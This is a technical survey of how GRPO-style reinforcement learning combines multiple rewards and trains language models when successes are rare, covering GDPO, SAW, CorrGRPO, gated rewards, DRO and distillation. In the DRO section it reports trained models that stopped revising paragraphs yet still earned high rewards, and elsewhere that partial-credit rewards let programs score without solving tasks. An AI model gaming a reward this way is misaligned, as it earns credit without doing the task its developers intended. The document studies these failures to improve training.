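The standard method is to add the rewards, with or without weights, and give GRPO the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, showed what this can hide. Take two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one attempt meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better attempt meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and the standard deviation are now both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both cases.)

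Meeting two goals therefore produces no larger an update than meeting one. The sum also doesn't show which goal an attempt met. If the goals are brevity and correctness, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1, so GRPO treats them as equally good.

Skipping the division by the standard deviation would give the two cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format.

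### Normalising each reward separately

Their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), from January 2026, applies the GRPO formula to each reward before adding the results. For n rewards, the combined advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where w_k is the weight of reward k, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of attempts at the same problem. A reward that is the same for every attempt contributes nothing. In the example, meeting one goal now gives −1 and +1, and meeting both gives −2 and +2. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

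GDPO does not always distinguish attempts that earn different combinations of rewards. *GDPO* gives an example of three attempts with rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and claims that the advantages are nonzero. With equal weights, however, the two sets of normalised scores are opposites and cancel. The scores for the short wrong answer and the long correct one cancel in the same way.

In the tool-use experiment, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. These results are averages over five runs.

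Liu and colleagues then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. GDPO beat GRPO on the AIME by 2.3 to 6.3 points, but all three models had scored 0.4 to 6.8 points higher before training. The smallest model's accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, while its share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO made this model much more concise with little loss of accuracy, but there is no sign here that it learned to solve harder problems.

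Adding rewards can even be harmful on a problem that the model never solves. Every attempt gets a correctness reward of 0, so only the length reward distinguishes the attempts, and under both GRPO and GDPO the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. In the mathematics runs, the models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and their correctness fell at first.

### Correcting for noise and overlap

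GDPO discards the original size of the differences between scores. This becomes a problem once the model has almost mastered one goal, as *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, June 2026) pointed out. Suppose four attempts score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a nearly mastered goal, where the differences are just noise, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 on a harder goal. Under GDPO, the first attempt gets −1.41 + 1.73 = +0.32 and the second gets +1.41 − 0.58 = +0.84, so the second is rewarded more even though it failed the harder goal.

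Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) reduces the weight of a reward when its scores barely vary relative to their mean:

$$w_k = n\,\frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over the whole batch. If the four attempts were the whole batch, the weights would be about 0.04 and 1.96, and the advantages of the first two attempts would become +3.33 and −1.07. In tool-use tests with two models, adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

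These weights are larger for rewards the model rarely earns than for rewards it rarely misses. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p, the ratio σ/μ is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 when p is 1% and 0.1 when p is 99%. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and breaks a safety rule 1% of the time, the safety reward gets about 1% of the total weight. He and colleagues let developers multiply these weights by fixed priorities, which could offset the imbalance. A reward with a success rate of exactly zero has no variation and gets no weight.

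Rewards can also overlap. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so separate rewards for compiling and passing partly repeat each other. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) observes that GRPO already responds to such overlap, because it divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, and the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts. When rewards rise and fall together, the denominator grows and the advantages shrink.

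But a reward on a large numerical scale can dominate that denominator. In an example with three rewards, two were almost perfectly correlated, yet the variance of the third made up 91% of the total. Correlation-Normalized GRPO (CorrGRPO) therefore uses correlations in place of covariances:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

where ρ_kl is the correlation between rewards k and l within the group, and equals 1 when k and l are the same. A reward that doesn't vary counts as 0.

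This correction undoes part of what GDPO achieved. When totals of 0 and 1 come from a single varying reward, the denominator is 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. When two rewards rise together to give totals of 0 and 2, the denominator is √4 = 2 and the advantages are the same. GDPO counts the second reward as another achievement, while CorrGRPO counts it as a repetition of the first. Which is right depends on whether the rewards measure different things, and correlation alone can't show that, because an honest attempt might be both correct and safe for unrelated reasons.

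CorrGRPO also changes only how much each group counts relative to other groups. It still ranks the attempts within a group by the plain sum of their rewards, so a reward on a large scale can outweigh the others.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. It had the best average at all four model sizes, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on LiveCodeBench than before training.

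### Gates

Another way to combine goals is to reward one only when the other is met. Adjusting their weights often doesn't achieve this. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed its behaviour, because brevity was so much easier to learn than mathematics.

They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The short wrong answer now scores 0, while the long correct one still scores 1. The table shows the effect on that model's AIME results.

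| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO raised accuracy above its starting point for the first time, though the model also wrote more overlong answers. A gate discards all differences between attempts that fail its condition. If every attempt is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, though this is better than teaching it to give short wrong answers.

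Gates can also protect against a reward that is easy to game. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, trained models on tasks such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper, where no program can check the answer. Their Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO) measures how likely the model finds a reference answer after its own reasoning. Most words in a long answer are about equally likely whatever the reasoning was, so DRO gives more weight to those whose probability varies between attempts. The reward for attempt i is

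$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\text{clip}\big(\pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j})\big)$$

where q is the question, c_i is the reasoning, y_j is a token of the reference answer, σ_j is how much its probability varies across the group, and ω controls the emphasis. The clipping limits very high and very low probabilities. Xu and colleagues call this a dense token-level reward, but it produces one number for the whole attempt.

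This reward can favor bad answers when used on its own, because GRPO compares attempts only with each other, and some will rank above the rest even when all of them are bad. Some trained models stopped revising the paragraph and still earned high rewards.

DRO therefore has the model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and checks that the reference answer meets them. It then applies two tests to the group of attempts. At least one attempt must meet each criterion, and each attempt in the top quarter by reward must meet at least 60% of the criteria. If either test fails, the trainer discards the group but keeps the question for later.

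On paragraph revision, the model trained with DRO's reward alone beat the original model in 57.8% of comparisons. Using the criteria directly as the reward gave 55.9%, while adding them to DRO as a gate gave 61.6%. Also filtering out groups whose attempts barely differ raised this to 63.7%. The gate added 1.9 points on medical questions and only 0.2 on legal contracts.

These tests don't account for how badly an attempt failed, and they may discard most groups on a difficult task. If no attempt meets one of the criteria, the model learns nothing from the group, even if some attempts were much better than others. The tests are also too loose to enforce a safety rule. With five criteria, an answer could break two and still earn one of the highest rewards. A strict safety condition would have to apply to each attempt, as the gate on length does.

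### Several scores for the reasoning

The rewards so far concern the answer or the form of the output. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score the reasoning itself, without dividing it into steps or knowing the correct answer. Their Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) combines three scores:

- Confidence is how probable the model found its own words, averaged over the reasoning and summed over the answer.
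- Relevance is how well the reasoning fits the question, any supplied documents and the answer, as judged by a second model.
- Coherence is the quality of the reasoning as a text, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

DRM normalises each score within the group, as GDPO does, and adds the scores with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Wang and colleagues first used the combined score to choose among answers to questions from a benchmark for reward models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen answer was correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a random choice. Coherence alone did almost exactly as well, and with another model it did slightly better than the combination, so nearly all the benefit on this test came from one large reward model.

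They then trained Llama on pairs of answers to the same questions, to prefer the answer with the highest DRM score to the one with the lowest. For comparison, they trained another copy to prefer a random correct answer to a random wrong one. On UltraFeedback, a test that resembles the training data, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 69.9% with DRM and fell to 65.4% with correctness. DRM also did better on tasks unlike the training data, with 48.4% on MATH500 compared with 43.4%, and 57.5% on predicting what code does compared with 52.6%.

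The two methods differ in more than the number of signals. DRM chose the two most extreme answers, while the correctness method chose at random, and DRM also used judgements from a much larger model. Better evidence for combining the scores is that training on each one separately helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

DRM can still rank answers when all of them are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of wrong answers ranked by DRM, and MATH500 accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.4%. Training on random pairs of wrong answers gave 40.0%. A correctness reward would have given no signal on such pairs. However, the model sometimes failed on these questions, which is different from never succeeding.

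The table shows results for GRPO with a reward for correct answers, with DRM, and with the two advantages added together. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and CodeScope tests understanding of code.

| Model and test | Before | Correctness | DRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 39.6% | 40.8% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 31.3% | 30.8% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
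| Llama-3.1-8B, CodeScope | 34.8% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.0% | 43.9% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeScope | 86.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The combination clearly helped Llama, while Qwen3 did about as well with DRM alone. DRM adds its scores together, so the total doesn't show whether an attempt was weak in relevance or coherence, and fluent text can make up for reasoning that doesn't address the question. Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so DRM doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

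### Using the signals in sequence

A trainer can use different signals at different stages instead of adding them together. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked how best to use a limited set of problems with checkable answers to produce a good small model. They used the problems to train a larger teacher with GRPO, then used token grades to pass the teacher's behaviour to the small model. The usual choice is to train the small model on the problems directly.

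In the transfer, the student first learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on solutions the teacher generated, then trains with on-policy distillation. The first stage matters because an untrained student rarely generates the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and during on-policy distillation the teacher scores only what the student generates.

Sang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the teacher's size or its training by repeating the transfer with the same teacher as it was before GRPO. The teachers had 8 billion parameters for the Qwen3 students, 70 billion for the Llama students and 32 billion for the Qwen2.5 students.

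| Student and test | GRPO on the student | Teacher before GRPO | Teacher after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 75.9% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 15.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 59.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (code) | 87.9% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

Learning from a larger teacher worked less well than direct training unless the teacher had been trained with GRPO. The Qwen3 student scored 78.6% on MATH with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, no better than with the 8-billion one. Both parts of the transfer helped. With the 8-billion teacher, the student scored 77.6% without the initial imitation and 76.0% without the token grades.

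The comparison holds the number of labelled problems constant but not the amount of computation, and training an 8-billion-parameter model takes more computation than training one with 1.7 billion. The advantage is therefore clearest when checkable problems are scarcer than computing power.

Token grades don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Sang and colleagues tested restoring the correctness reward with a final round of GRPO on the student. Using half the problems for the teacher and the transfer gave 75.4% on MATH, and GRPO on the other half raised this to 78.5%. The same amount of extra training on problems the student had already seen gave only 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher and the transfer gave a slightly higher score, 79.3%.

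This order of training requires a teacher that can solve the task at least occasionally. A larger model may succeed once in a hundred attempts where a small one never does, and GRPO can build on those successes. But if no available model can solve the task, the teacher's correctness reward is as uninformative as the student's would have been.

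## Can training start when the model never succeeds?

If no available model ever solves a task, an outcome reward provides no learning signal. Researchers disagree about whether other rewards or other training problems can produce a first success. This is part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

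### Sharpening or discovery

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave open models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, code and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved at least once almost every problem that the trained model solved.

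With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could reach a clear verdict on six hard AIME questions, and the base model had produced valid reasoning for five of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it then, makes a model better at what it can already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts, so a teacher can apparently supply new ways of reasoning.

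Some of this evidence has other possible explanations. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts add less, even if the model's best reasoning has improved. Yue and colleagues checked this by raising the randomness of the trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind the base model, so lost variety explains only part of the gap. They also found that the base model assigned a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers. But this test used two problems, and the average over a long answer can be high even if one step that the rest depends on is improbable.

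It is also unclear when a model "already" has an ability. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time, like the random walker in the corridor, completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. One could call this sharpening, even though nobody would have obtained a solution from the base model in practice. Yue and colleagues accept that random text would eventually contain any solution, and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. They also leave open whether longer training or better exploration would change the result.

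In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) worked out how many successes a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games to control how often the models saw the right move. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but if it keeps failing, the lock may have changed and the player should switch to another tool. The researchers made this switch rare in the games and then applied GRPO with a reward for winning.

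GRPO can reinforce the switch only through groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If an attempt at problem i does this with probability q_i, and each group has N attempts, the expected number of such groups in a run is

$$E = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - q_i)^N\right]$$

About one run in ten learned the switch with an E of 10, about half with an E of about 35, and about nine in ten with an E of 80. Most runs learned it for all nine tested rules or for none. When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the games, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget. Continuing one run also worked better than restarting. Nine of ten single runs learned the switch, but only three of ten did when the same budget was spread over eight restarts from the base model.

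At a success rate of 0.1% with groups of 16, reaching an E of 35 takes about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. The figure of 35 applies to these games and to models of at most 85 million parameters, and lowering the learning rate alone doubled or tripled it. Still, the formula explains how the same method can look like sharpening in a short run and discovery in a long one. A larger budget doesn't help if the success rate is zero on every problem, because E then stays at zero.

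### Partial credit, then strict scoring

Sun and colleagues designed their Manufactoria puzzles to test training on tasks the model never solves. In one family, called HAS, the model has to write a program that accepts a robot if the robot's coloured tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. The program can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose its next action by the colour in front. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed in all 128 attempts. If it failed that many times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate is probably below about 0.02%.

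Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 other puzzles from the family in three ways. With a strict reward for passing every test, it made no progress. With the share of tests passed as the reward, its programs improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, with fewer than 0.01% passing every test. In the third run, they first trained the model on partial credit, then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

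Training on the partial reward probably stalled because programs can score well without solving the puzzle. A program that rejects every tape, for example, passes every test in which rejection is correct. But the warm-up made complete solutions just common enough for some to earn the strict reward. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps.

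This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what the base model solves in a realistic number of attempts. It is harder to judge how new the skill was. In one failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print, the base model already proposed a sensible method, tracking how much of the sequence had appeared so far, but its program rejected any tape that didn't start with the sequence. The trained model used the same method but kept scanning after a mismatch. At least in this example, training taught the model to correctly implement a method it could already propose.

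A 14-billion-parameter model from another family also showed a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. But the recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder family of problems in which a program has to put colours at the front of the tape. Programs can add colours only at the end, so they have to move the rest of the tape around. The share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test.

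Two methods for shortening the plateau had mixed results. Adding up to three earlier successes to a puzzle's new group of attempts made the rise start earlier but slowed the final improvement. Also showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue made the rise start earlier too, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so they used only the strict reward. After 300 steps, the model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50% to 75% one level up, 15% to 50% two levels up, and less than 10% three levels up. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as handling gravity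 and a moving container, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats perfectly. These tests don't show whether a skill learned from zero, like the one in the HAS puzzles, transfers equally well.

### Partial credit on ordinary coding problems

Li and colleagues tried the same rewards on 3,521 ordinary programming problems and found no lasting benefit from rewarding the share of tests passed. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, that reward sped up progress early in training, but final first-try accuracy on new problems was 40.9%, compared with 40.6% for the strict reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the strict reward was ahead by 57.6% to 55.6%, and it was also ahead on the two other models they tested.

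They also tried the training schedule that had worked for Sun and colleagues, with 256 steps of partial credit followed by 512 steps of strict scoring. First-try accuracy was again 40.6%, and accuracy with 16 attempts was 57.8%, so starting with partial credit made practically no difference.

To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which no attempt in a group passed every test, so a strict reward would give no update. For each problem, they obtained a correct program from a stronger model, made one small update using partial credit, and measured whether the correct program had become more likely. On average, its likelihood hardly increased. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, the same kind of update did make the original more likely.

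The updates from individual attempts often pulled the model in opposite directions. For each position in a grid, one problem asks for the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and divided the result by each entry, passing 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another attempt was closer to a correct solution, but a logical error made it fail every test. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, so the model would learn to prefer the first approach even though it is too slow to solve the problem.

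Li and colleagues asked a language model to sort the failed programs into near misses and fundamentally wrong approaches. On 57.4% of the 392 problems, at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one. With stricter instructions or a different judge, that share fell as low as 21.5%. The small-update test also tracks only one correct program per problem, and the update might have made a different correct program more likely.

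The two teams' results can be reconciled by differences between their problems. On the ordinary problems, training with either reward produced a model that could solve about three quarters of the training set, so the strict reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. At the start, the model solved none of the HAS puzzles. Those puzzles also all need much the same method, so a small improvement on one can help with the others, whereas a programming contest problem may need an algorithm that no other problem in the set uses. But 774 of the ordinary problems remained unsolved under both rewards, so partial credit does not seem to help a model learn to solve hard problems in a mixed collection the way it did in a single family.

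### Step scores when every continuation fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several methods that might help a model succeed for the first time. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has ten branches of length ten leading out from the centre, and has to write the path to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this.

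The first method, VinePPO, rewards each step for the change it makes in the model's own success rate. The second method, the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, used the untrained model as the prover and gave it four tries each time. Every completion failed, so both methods gave every step a reward of zero.

Another method rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, the method gives the failures very large negative weights. The model's answers broke down into repeated characters. Keeping the model closer to its starting point prevented this, but the model still never found a path.

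All these methods succeeded on a graph with three branches of length three, where the base model already found the path about 20% of the time, so the failures are unlikely to come from a programming error.

Prakash and Buvanesh then computed the progress rewards with two much better provers, which could solve the large graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. The step rewards were now nonzero about 50% and 60% of the time, but the student still never solved a large graph, and its answers again often turned into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the student, so the steps that helped a prover did not help the student.

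The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four tries, so if the graphs were about equally hard, the weaker one would have a 98.5% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.35⁴) before the student wrote anything. A wrong answer reduces that chance to zero, so any wrong answer's progress rewards add up to about −0.98. The updates would then mostly make the student's own words less likely without making a better alternative more likely, which is consistent with the repetition. A prover of intermediate strength might have worked better, but this experiment did not include one.

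### Adding easier tasks

Prakash and Buvanesh had more success when they changed the training problems and kept the right-or-wrong reward. They mixed the large graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of length five, which the base model could sometimes solve. The model learned both, and solved the large graphs about 85% of the time. A model trained only on the smaller graphs already solved 65% of the large ones, so most of the improvement came from a skill that carried over from the smaller graphs. Once the model could solve some large graphs, the right-or-wrong reward could train it to solve more.

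Two other kinds of easier graph did not help:

- With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten.
- With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to back out of a wrong branch.

In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model had learned only the easy half of the training set. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned to solve the large ones. A trainer may therefore not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help.

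Sun and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their puzzles. They trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost completely mastered HAS after training on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after training on puzzles about comparing numbers, with colours as binary digits. Finding a pattern in a tape is closer to what HAS requires than comparing numbers is, so similar difficulty was not enough.

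*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training on easier tasks first only has to make success on the hard problem possible for GRPO to have a chance of a useful update. But easier tasks have to exist, and the base model has to solve some of them. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one model on one kind of task, and they leave open how far their findings extend to mathematics and code.

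### How much the reward has to reveal

Clay and colleagues directly changed the model's starting chance of success. Their two tasks were to write a particular film quotation, beginning "life is like a box of chocolates", and to solve a single AIME problem. They trained some models to make the target more likely, and trained others away from it until it no longer appeared in their samples. They then compared a right-or-wrong reward with a dense one.

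For the quotation, the dense reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer text. For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave partial credit for five milestones in the solution. The table shows how often each model produced the target.

| Model and task | Before | Right-or-wrong reward | Dense reward |
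|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces. The dense reward made a large difference, but only where the model already had a small chance of success. The 3.9% on the AIME problem is 5 correct answers in 128 attempts, so it was not unsolved in the sense used for the HAS puzzles. No model that started at 0% produced its target. The models were also trained and tested on the same single target, so the experiment gives little evidence about solving other problems.

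The AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. The five milestones are worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, a total of 0.6, and only the correct answer earns 1. An answer of 118, which counts one pair twice, also earns 0.6. The model that had learned to avoid the answer raised its average reward to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn. It had apparently learned to reach nearly all the milestones, but it never gave the right answer.

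The dense rewards in these experiments contained very different amounts of information about the solution. The table compares cases where the model had no observed successes at the start.

| Task | Dense reward | Information from outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search | Step credit from the model's own completions | Only whether a path is correct | No success |
| Graph search | Progress according to a trained prover | The abilities of a model that solves 65% or 85% | No success |
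| HAS puzzles | Share of tests passed, then strict scoring | The correct outcome of each test | Nearly 100% |
| PREPEND puzzles | Share of tests passed | The correct outcome of each test | No success |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | Closeness to the quotation | The entire quotation | No success |
| AIME problem, model trained away from the answer | Credit for milestones | The main steps and the answer | Milestones but no correct answer |

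These results may mean that a dense reward helps at zero success only if it adds information that the model's own attempts lack. Step scores calculated from the model's own success rate add none, because when that rate is zero at every step, the difference between steps is also zero. The one clear success, on the HAS puzzles, fits this reading because the tests showed which wrong programs were less wrong. SDPO's occasional first solutions to very hard coding questions also fit, since error messages supplied the missing information.

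But outside information was often not enough. The capable provers had plenty of it, and the closeness score used the whole answer. To be useful, a score must separate the attempts that the model actually writes, and the better-scoring ones must lead towards a solution. The provers' scores may have given little information about which of the student's steps were worth keeping. On ordinary code, the share of tests passed separated the attempts but often ranked them wrongly. On the AIME problem, the ranking was good until the last step, which the model never took.

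The information doesn't have to come from a dense reward, either. With the easier graphs, it came from the choice of problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes another way, in which the model is given the first part of a reference solution and has to finish it. The trainer adjusts the length of this head start until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. If a model never solves a problem from scratch but succeeds 10% of the time from the halfway point and 60% from three quarters of the way through, the trainer would reach a 30% target with a head start somewhere between the two. The reward is still right or wrong, and the updates apply only to the part that the model writes. This made a substantial share of previously hopeless training problems learnable. The method requires a written solution to each problem, and the model doesn't directly practice the opening, often the hardest part, until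 the head start has shrunk to nothing.

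## Do more graded tokens explain the gains?

On-policy distillation often improves a model faster than outcome rewards do. A popular explanation is that the student receives far more information, because the teacher grades thousands of tokens in an attempt that would otherwise get a single score. If so, developers should grade as many tokens as they can. But a teacher's grades also differ from an outcome reward in what they measure and where they apply. Several experiments in 2026 tried to separate these effects by discarding most of the grades.

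### Counting bits

The information in a result depends on how surprising it is. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. On average, a pass-or-fail score therefore carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The pass/fail result of an attempt carries an average of 1 bit when the success rate p is 50%, and less at any other rate. When p is 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits and a failure carries 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. When p is 0.1%, the average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.011 bits. A thousand attempts then carry about 11 bits in total, slightly more than a three-digit number does. A model that starts with one success in 100,000 attempts has to improve a thousandfold, to a success rate of 1%, before an attempt carries even 0.08 bits.

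Token grades have no such limit, because each additional grade can add information. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning provides O(1) bits per attempt, a fixed amount regardless of the attempt's length, while distillation provides O(N) bits, which can grow with the number of tokens, N.

Toby Ord estimated in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of the process. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so an outcome reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a score, the figure is below 0.000001. By these estimates, pretraining supplies at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on reasoning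 problems, and at least 3 million times as much as on million-token tasks.

### Bits received and bits that help

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may not absorb all the information it receives. He also points out that some information is more useful than the rest, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely does. His best guess is that reinforcement learning works anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that the missing information makes what it teaches less broad.

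A more direct explanation is how relevant the grades are to solving the problem. Unlike an outcome score, a teacher's grades also depend on wording. If the teacher grades "four" higher than "4" and the student writes "4", the lower grade doesn't help the student solve the problem. Thousands of such grades can outweigh the few that are relevant.

Reinforcement learning may also need very little information if pretraining has already given the model a good strategy among many poor ones. Picking one option out of a million takes only twenty bits, so a modest number of informative scores could be enough to select that strategy. Learning a strategy the model lacks, as it may on an unsolved task, takes far more information.

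Grading many tokens does not necessarily change the model very much. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* that on-policy distillation makes small changes to a limited set of parameters. Training only those parameters worked nearly as well as training the whole model.

Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning can't show whether the number of graded tokens matters, because the teacher's grades also contain knowledge that an outcome reward lacks. A better test keeps the same teacher and varies only the number of tokens it grades.

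### One or two tokens per attempt

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran this test on mathematics with nine pairs of Qwen3 students and teachers in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (September 2026). The student wrote attempts of up to 8,192 tokens, but the update used the grades of only one or two tokens from each attempt. The researchers tried a random token, the token with the highest grade, the token with the lowest grade, and the highest- and lowest-graded tokens together.

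The table shows average accuracy over three sets of competition problems. Liu and colleagues trained the "GRPO" teachers themselves, with one or five passes through the training problems. The "Instruct" teachers were existing models.

| Student and teacher | Before | All tokens | One random | Highest | Lowest | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B base, 4B GRPO (one pass) | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
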